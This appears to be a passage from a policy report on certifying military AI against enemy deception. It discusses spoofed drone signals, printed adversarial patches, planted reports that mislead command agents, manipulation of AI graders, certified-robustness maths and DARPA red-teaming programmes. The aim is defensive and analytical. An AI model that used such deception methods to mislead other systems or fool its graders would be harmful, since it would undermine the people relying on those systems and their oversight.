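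Researchers who study how states might verify AI agreements have looked for ways to share less information. A neutral body could run the tests, much as international inspectors check nuclear material and chemical plants. B would then have to trust the testers' skill, and A would have to trust them to keep its secrets. The body would also be a target for foreign intelligence services, because it would know the weaknesses of several armies' systems. It may also struggle to recruit attackers as good as those who work for a large state.

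Another option is to give B only a summary, such as "pass". In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show an inspector only a green or red light. That suits plutonium because the question is fixed and the measurement doesn't depend on how hard the inspector tries. The result of an adversarial test does depend on effort. If B thinks there is an even chance that the testers barely tried, in which case 95 percent of fragile systems would pass, a pass should raise its confidence that the system is robust to only about 59 percent. A summary could add the number of attempts and the computing power used while revealing little about A's secrets. It would still omit the attackers' quality, which matters because Gemini 4 Argon looked secure against weaker models until copies of itself attacked it.

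A could also let B attack a substitute, perhaps an older model or an export version. B would learn about A's engineering in general but less about the drones on its border. A substitute more like the real system would give B better evidence, but also better practice at attacking that system. In the agent contest described earlier, many attacks that had beaten the least vulnerable model also worked on the others, so even a substitute that isn't a close copy could help B find attacks that work on the real system.

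With any of these methods, B must also verify that A has fielded the tested version. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, can confirm this on the day of an inspection. But A can load different software the next day, much more easily than it can build a new missile silo.

### Deception as an excuse

After the strike on the guard post, A tells B that somebody deceived A's drone. A would say this if it were innocent, if its detector were badly made, or if it had ordered the strike, so B learns nothing from the statement.

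Governments already dispute whether an incursion was deliberate or caused by electronic warfare. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the chief of Belarus's general staff said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate.

B does badly with any fixed response. If it always accepts the excuse, A can strike at will and has less reason to make its drones hard to fool. If it always rejects the excuse, C's trick works every time.

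Investigators could use good logs to distinguish some of these possibilities, if the logs include the raw inputs as well as the drone's conclusions. Counterfeit satellite signals can leave traces, such as an unusual strength, a single direction of arrival for all the signals, or a conflict with the readings from the drone's inertial unit. If an image was saved, investigators can rerun the same version of the detector on it and see whether it makes the same mistake.

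Such records can expose human error, as they did after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's own recorded data showed it climbing. The data would have been less conclusive about a forged signal, because a log stores a good forgery exactly as it stores a real signal.

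Logs also have to survive and be disclosed. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, and jamming may stop it from transmitting its logs beforehand. A holds whatever logs remain and can conceal them. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet searchers recovered its flight recorders, and Moscow kept the recovery secret until 1992. A could reduce the suspicion by depositing a fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral body. This would expose later editing, but not records that A had falsified from the start.

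A joint inquiry could compare A's record of the drone's inputs with the wreckage held by B and perhaps B's own recordings of the radio spectrum. If both sides' evidence shows a counterfeit signal at the same minute, A's excuse becomes much more believable. Identifying the sender is harder, since it might be C, B or even A itself, and poisoned data would be harder still to trace. Whether A should have guarded against the trick is a matter of judgement, which recordings can't settle. To clear its name, A would also have to show B exactly which inputs mislead its drones.

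States have shown limited interest in outside inquiries. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. Peru's delegate was willing to drop the word "internal" at the group's final session, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair instead shortened the paragraph to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a later United Nations transcript. Britain's delegate explained that "traceable" AI is AI whose data and decision logic people can track and reconstruct. An inquiry would need that ability, but she then suggested that the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability.

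A and B could also agree in advance that A will pay for any strike beyond the line, whatever caused it. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects works this way. A state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, without proof of fault, unless the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. A similar rule for drones would give A a strong reason to make them hard to deceive. The exception would apply if B lured a drone across the line, but someone would still have to establish that B had done so. Compensation would also arrive long after B had decided whether to retaliate.

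### What states have agreed

The agreement closest to this subject is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to give military AI systems "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance within their well-defined uses", and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

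The declaration does not mention deception by an enemy. A state that defined the use of its drones as patrolling in ordinary radio conditions could meet the testing clause by testing only in those conditions. The declaration also gives B no way to check compliance. It asks that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, say that this is not meant to suggest or require access for anyone outside that state's defence establishment. Steene helped to develop the declaration, so this is good evidence of what its drafters intended. Steene and Jenks also stress that the declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate.

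The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It covers loss of control and misuse, including in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not military use or an enemy who deceives a system. Its signatories call for independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities and agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, but B would learn the most about A's drones from the sensitive findings.

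A and B could most usefully copy the Paris Call's plan for rapid alerts and for sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between governments. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, but not the United States, China or Russia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA thinks the document lacks teeth.

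On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva pledged further talks to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) was more pessimistic, saying that efforts to set rules had stalled.

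The drafters can start from the elements that the expert group adopted in September. The December 2025 draft of those elements would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", and calls for testing that includes "realistic simulations". ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 version as calling for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The December draft does not mention spoofing, decoys or deception, and the chair's summary of the main late changes, made the day before adoption, mentions no such addition.

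A lawyer for B could argue that realistic combat includes an enemy who cheats, and that A can't anticipate effects that C can redirect. That is a fair reading, but A's lawyer could answer that the negotiators knew about spoofing and left it out.

The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems certainly knew about spoofing, because its 2019 guiding principles mention it. The principles, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce in full in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, say that states acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British group named after the treaty clause on weapons reviews, reads this as a general requirement to manage access to weapons, with some high-tech issues added.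 That reading seems right, and it would not cover a truck painted to deceive a weapon, since painting a truck requires no access to the weapon. Under the principle, states also need only consider safeguards. They don't have to test for spoofing or tell a neighbour what they found.

### Is partial assurance enough?

An arms-control negotiator might find B's position less alarming than it sounds, because no arms treaty has offered certainty. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in the 1980s, considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Small-scale cheating could escape notice under that standard, but the treaties were still worth having. By the same reasoning, B does not need proof that nobody can fool A's drones, and 71 percent is a real improvement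 on 50.

But Nitze's standard suits deliberate violations that take time to build up, such as a hidden stock of missiles. A deceived drone can strike within minutes, against A's wishes, and satellites have nothing to photograph beforehand. B can't respond in time if the whole violation is a single explosion.

Arms control agreements about procedure offer a better model. In 1972, after years of their navies harassing each other at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of conduct, such as not simulating attacks by aiming guns at each other's ships. They also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents. A could similarly promise B that it will have an officer approve each strike near the border, announce patrols in advance, keep a telephone line open, and suspend flights after an incident. Whether A keeps these promises is mostly up to A. C can spoof a drone, but it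 would have much more trouble making A cancel an announcement. B can also check some of the promises itself, for instance by calling the telephone line.

Sharing methods also reveals less than sharing results. The UN draft encourages states to voluntarily share their practices in legal reviews, and Britain's delegate argued in September that such exchanges can build international confidence in the standards states apply. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Austria objected to relying on these reviews in 2019, arguing that they do not contribute to international standards because each state conducts them at its own discretion.

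Procedures also depend on inputs, though less than behaviour does. The officer who approves a strike may be looking at a false picture, and jamming may block an order to turn back. The Political Declaration's safeguard is to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour, but this works only if somebody notices, and a well-deceived drone seems to be behaving normally. B also can't see whether A's officer studies each target or approves a hundred an hour.

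A could therefore keep every procedural promise and still kill B's soldiers, but the procedures can delay B's decision to retaliate. If A grounds its drones and answers the telephone within minutes of a strike, the two sides have some time to compare recordings before B decides whether to fire back. This delay may improve B's safety more than another test would.

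## What can still be certified, and for how long?

The state that owns the drones still has to decide whether to field them, even if announced patrols and a telephone line reassure a neighbour. Nobody can honestly certify that a detector will find every tank whatever the enemy paints on it, but it may be possible to certify some smaller claims. How well each claim holds up in a war depends mostly on how much it relies on inputs that the enemy controls.

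### Narrow claims for agents

Richard and colleagues propose that testers of AI agents in military command defend several narrow claims instead of the broad claim that an agent performs well.

One narrow claim is that the agent is fit for a bounded mission, meaning a particular role in a stated setting. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for, then test it in a sample of those conditions. A headquarters could similarly declare that its agent proposes supply routes, reads eight named sources and never handles targets. Richard and colleagues concede that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road network, because an enemy contests it.

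Testers can also claim that certain rules hold while the agent runs. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that breaks a rule before the order goes out. For the agent that would leave the main attack exposed, the rule might be that no unit protecting an attack moves without an officer's approval. A planted instruction could lead the agent to propose the move, but it wouldn't affect a checker that doesn't read documents. An enemy could still corrupt the list of units protecting the attack. Mission goals written in ordinary language are also too vague to check this way, so the rules can keep a plan within limits but can't ensure that it's good.

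A third kind of claim concerns how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Testers give it the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record every step. If the agent later behaves outside the measured range, that is a reason to investigate. But a high average score can hide a task on which the agent is erratic, and an agent that has accepted a well-written false report may behave normally.

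It is harder to show that testers can recognise an unsafe plan whose result looks acceptable. Language models can grade an agent's recorded steps cheaply, but in an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes may therefore be able to influence the agent's grades.

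Any claim that testers can't support with evidence stays on record as an unknown, with a named person responsible for it and a condition that ends the approval. For example, a headquarters might not know whether planted reports in the local language can mislead its AI agent. It could make its intelligence chief responsible for that question and let the approval lapse after 90 days, or sooner if anyone finds such a report.

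This proposal rests on a review of 240 testing practices, which drew on 26 documents and about a dozen interviews but no experiments. Many of the methods that Richard and colleagues recommend have been described only in preprints, and none has been proven in a military command. Richard and colleagues show how to build a more honest assurance case, but they have not yet shown that it would hold up against an enemy.

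### A proof about small changes

For some models, mathematical proofs can replace part of the testing. A robustness guarantee is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every change to an input within a stated limit. If the limit covered everything an enemy could do, a red team could not find an attack that changed the output.

The best-known method, randomized smoothing, dates from 2019. Earlier methods often struggled with large modern networks, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Lécuyer and colleagues derived a guarantee from the mathematics of data privacy, and Cohen and colleagues then worked out a tight limit for it.

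Smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. The operator makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the most common label as the answer. Call the noise's standard deviation σ, the share of copies that receive the winning label pA, and the share that receive the runner-up pB. The answer is then sure to stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

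radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value.

The formula works because an enemy who changes the image by a distance d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two worst-case shares become equal when d reaches the radius, so the winner stays ahead after any smaller change.

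Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where each pixel's red, green and blue values run from 0 to 1. If pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If an enemy adds a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes every colour value in it by 0.5, 1,200 values change, and the size of the change is √(1,200 × 0.5²), or about 17.3. That is about 15 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover the patch. The enemy could change at most five colour values by 0.5 and stay within the radius, which is less than two pixels.

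Covering this patch by adding noise, with the same vote shares, would require a σ of about 7.4, which would obscure an image whose values only run from 0 to 1. Using more copies would not help much. Even if all of 10,000 copies receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9 percent confident only that pA is at least 0.9993, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With σ at 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.6.

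The guarantee does cover faint noise across the whole picture. A change of size 1.16, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, alters each colour value by less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An enemy could make such a change by breaking into a drone's data link, but not by painting an object.

### What guarantees cover now

A guarantee is also based on the picture the system receives. If the patch was on the wing when the drone took its photograph, the proof applies to the patched photograph and may show only that the wrong answer is stable. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general point with a hypothetical classifier that gives every image the same label, with a vote share of 75 percent. It would earn a guarantee for every image without recognising anything.

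Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence research agency, add that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images. The guarantees also don't cover hidden triggers in a model. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees the certified distances learns where not to search, and they want only trusted users to see them.

Certification methods have advanced since 2019. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends a different kind of guarantee, which needs no random copies, to models with a billion parameters. It criticises smoothing because up to about one in a thousand certified answers may be less stable than certified, and because each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs. The computing load seems the more serious problem for a small drone, which would need 300,000 runs a second to check 30 frames a second with 10,000 copies each. *Should We Pay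 This Much for Robustness?* (2026), however, finds that smoothing works better than the alternatives with large models and datasets.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends smoothing guarantees from photographs to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. The software withstood a fixed set of attacks at a rate up to 30 percentage points higher than its guarantee required, although the two figures cover different sets of inputs. This suggests the guarantees are cautious within their limits, but it doesn't show how the software would handle attacks outside them.

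Some of the better evidence for protection against printed patches comes from defences that carry no guarantee. In outdoor tests reported in *ARMOR* (2026), patches on car roofs cut an ordinary aerial detector's average confidence that it saw a car from 0.83 to 0.01, while a detector with the new defence kept a confidence of 0.75. Some printed patterns clearly do work, so it would be a mistake to rely too much on the failures of RAND's patches and the printed decals. In blurred images without any patch, the defended detector's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary detector. The patches came from an attack on another model, so an enemy who studied the defence might do better.

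*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too, but they performed much worse on patches photographed from the front than from the side. One of the best defences on digital images fell behind several others on the photographs because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture. A certificate for such a defence would have to list the angles and distances at which it was tested.

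### Safeguards around the model

An army can also accept that an enemy will sometimes fool the model, and add safeguards that don't depend on it.

Combining sensors is the best-supported of these. It stops a deception aimed at a single sensor, such as a printed patch, but not a decoy that copies an object's shape, heat and radar reflection together, and it does not protect against deceptive text. DARPA treats an attack on several sensors as the realistic case. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders on DARPA's programme of attacks on military AI in field exercises, requires the red team to consider effects on more than one sensor. The programme's ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and its drone has ordinary and thermal cameras.

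Checking data's provenance, or where it came from, stops an enemy from substituting a forged file or inserting a fake sensor feed. After a deception comes to light, it also lets staff trace which conclusions rested on the false report. But an authentic photograph may show an inflatable decoy launcher, and a real news site may publish a lie. Richard and colleagues point out that software has to record an item's origin when it creates the item, and that few systems do. Once agents have passed a falsehood to one another, some may act on it before a correction arrives.

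Limits on area and time don't prevent deception, but they can reduce the damage, depending on how the system enforces them. Spoofing can make a drone cross a boundary on a map, but a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has a 30-minute battery can travel only 50 kilometres in still air, whatever position it computes. If its crew launches it 80 kilometres from the border, the owner can certify that it will not cross, with a margin for wind. This is among the strongest claims available for an armed drone, because it depends on the battery and the launch site, which no enemy signal can change. The drone may still attack the wrong vehicle within those 50 kilometres, and the claim is no use to an army that needs to fight at the border.

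Human confirmation helps most when the person can see something the model can't interpret, such as a truck with zebra stripes. It does not help with objects the model never flags or with deceptions that also fool people. Richard and colleagues cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was often a better predictor than experience of how well people took over. A high approval rate may mean that the system is good or that the officer has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues want commands to record rejections and the reasons for them. A command could also insert known false recommendations into an exercise and count how many its officers approve, because without such a test the approval step shows only that an operator was present.

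Fallback modes make a system more cautious when something seems wrong. DARPA's RACER programme developed self-driving off-road vehicles. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the software changes speed and route when it detects signs of unusual conditions, such as warning cones or an awkwardly parked vehicle. This protects against inputs the software detects as unusual, but not against a deception that looks ordinary.

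An enemy can also exploit a vehicle's caution. A few cones on a supply road might slow a whole convoy, and the red team measures its success against SABER's ground vehicle mainly by how much it reduces the vehicle's average speed. A fallback mode therefore replaces one kind of failure with another, which is good if the vehicle would otherwise hit a bus but bad if it is carrying ammunition to troops under attack.

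### GARD and SABER

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to improve on existing defences, which DARPA (2019) described as built for specific, predefined attacks. The programme was due to end in the 2024 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools.

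DARPA's *GARD* lists what the programme released to other researchers: a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacks and defences, a collection of photographs of printed patches, and "test dummies", or examples of common approaches to defence. It gives no figure for how much harder any system became to deceive. Armory lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions, but DARPA (2021) describes it as a way to test them against known attacks, so a defence that does well there may still fail against an attacker who adapts. GARD's public legacy is better testing equipment, which is useful but falls well short of the guarantee in the programme's name.

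SABER began in 2025 with the more modest aim of building a red team that can attack complete military systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". They could be smaller than laboratory results suggest, as RAND expected, or larger if an enemy combines several methods.

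*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, which programme manager Nathaniel Bastian (2025) presented to bidders, sets out a 24-month plan. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone. It can combine physical tricks, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Each exercise includes four experiments. The red team has to improve on its first score by 20 percent in the third experiment, and DARPA hopes for a 40 percent improvement in the fourth.

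The score, R, combines the system's remaining performance under attack (P) with the time (T) and cost (C) of preparing the attack:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

The three weights θ add up to one. Suppose they are equal, the vehicle drives at half its normal speed under attack (P = 0.5), and time and cost, on scales from 0 to 1, are 0.4 and 0.3. The average of the three values is 0.4, so R is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the team later prepares the same attack much faster, so that T falls to 0.1, R rises by a third to 3.3, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. This is a sensible way to judge a red team, since an enemy can repeat fast and cheap attacks. But a certifying official would also need P, because R alone does not show how much the attack slowed the vehicle.

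Bastian also pointed out in the presentation that no organisation in the Pentagon had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. An official who accepts a clean red-team report therefore has no standard way to tell whether the team was any good.

SABER is also limited to models that perceive and classify, so Agent Network would fall outside it. Bastian told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kind of AI in battlefield systems. DARPA was still hiring contractors in early 2026, when BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results appear to have become public by early December.

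### What should end an approval

A change to the model is the simplest reason to withdraw a certificate, because the owner knows when it happens. New data sources, tools or partner agents should count as changes too. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. Certifying each model separately would have missed this risk.

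An agent can also change without an update, because it accumulates memories. Richard and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of the agent on the day of certification, giving it a sample of the working agent's inputs, and comparing how the two behave. If their behaviour diverges, the certificate may no longer describe the working agent. Nobody has established how much divergence should trigger a new test. If the same false report misleads both, comparing them will not reveal the error.

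An enemy that captures a system can practise deceiving it. If a rare and expensive system comes down where the enemy could have recovered it, its owner should assume the enemy has a copy and suspend any claim that relied on secrecy. That rule would not work for a drone that an army uses by the hundred, because the enemy will probably have one within days. For such drones, testers should give the red team a copy from the start, so that the certificate never depends on secrecy.

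A new enemy tactic is harder to detect, but it need not void the whole certificate. When striped trucks appeared, Ukraine would have had reason to suspend any claim about how well its drones found painted trucks while keeping the claim about plain ones. But someone has to notice that the tactic affects a certificate. An intelligence analyst who sees photographs of the trucks may not know which models the army has certified, and the test team may not see the photographs. Naming an owner for each certificate is useful mainly because the analyst then knows whom to call.

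Every certificate also needs an expiry date. The most successful deceptions go unnoticed, and an expiry date is the only one of these conditions that takes effect even if nobody has noticed anything.

### How fast retesting must be

Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between military equipment, which armies buy over decades, and its software, which must change within days or hours. They say that in Ukraine the ability to update software quickly can affect the outcome of fighting over months rather than years. This is a general observation, without figures for how often drone makers there issue updates, but it fits the episodes from the war that can be dated. For example, more jam-resistant guidance for the JDAM bomb helped for roughly two months in 2023, so a one-year certificate issued when the guidance arrived would have been out of date for most of that year.

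Slow retesting can leave a detector in use long after the enemy has learned to fool it. Suppose an enemy needs eight weeks to find a way round each new version. The defender then needs a week to notice, a week to retrain the model, and more time to test it. If testing takes two weeks, each cycle lasts 12 weeks and the detector performs as certified for eight of them, or two-thirds of the time. If testing takes 26 weeks, the cycle lasts 36 weeks and the share falls to 22 percent. The defender might then be safer with a hastily tested model than with an old one that the enemy already knows how to fool.

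Computers can rerun a library of old photographs and known attacks overnight, but searching for new attacks takes longer. The search matters because the retrained Go programs beat attackers they had already faced but lost to new ones. AI attackers like those in the DeepMind experiments could shorten the search, and Bastian wants SABER to lead to software that automatically chooses suitable attacks for a given system.

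An army could also approve a new version in stages. After one night of tests, it might let the detector suggest where a surveillance drone should look. After two weeks of attacks by a red team, it might let the detector suggest targets to an operator. Richard and colleagues include staged fielding among their proposals. It suits deception well because the army gives the detector tasks where mistakes are more serious only as it gathers more evidence, though an army that is losing will be tempted to skip the stages.

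### Is there a fixed system to certify?

An engineer might object that if the model changes every few weeks, a certificate describes a version that has already been replaced by the time anyone relies on it. On this view, the state should certify the developer's methods rather than the product.

Sofia and colleagues want defence programmes to demonstrate incremental certification between 2027 and 2029, so that an update would not mean repeating the whole certification. In ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change to one part doesn't affect another, but retraining a network can alter its response to any image, including images unrelated to the update. A developer who teaches a detector about striped trucks can't assume that it still recognises plain ones as well as before, so most of the network's old test results need checking again.

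But certifying only the developer's methods would not tell a commander whether the version on the drone is good, since a careful developer can still produce a bad one. One compromise is to agree in advance on a limited range of changes, as the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices do. Richard and colleagues mention such plans as a possible model. For example, an army could allow new training images but forbid new kinds of target. Unlike patients, enemies may study each update for weaknesses, so a military plan would also need to require testers to attack each version.

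The objection is much weaker for the parts around the network. The battery, the launch site and the program that blocks forbidden orders can stay the same through a hundred updates to the detector. An army can test these parts thoroughly and rely on the results for years, as long as no update changes them. A certificate for the detector should cover one version and one use, and expire within weeks.

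Freezing the detector would satisfy the engineer, because its certification documents would stay up to date. But it would help the enemy more, by giving them unlimited time to search for its weaknesses.
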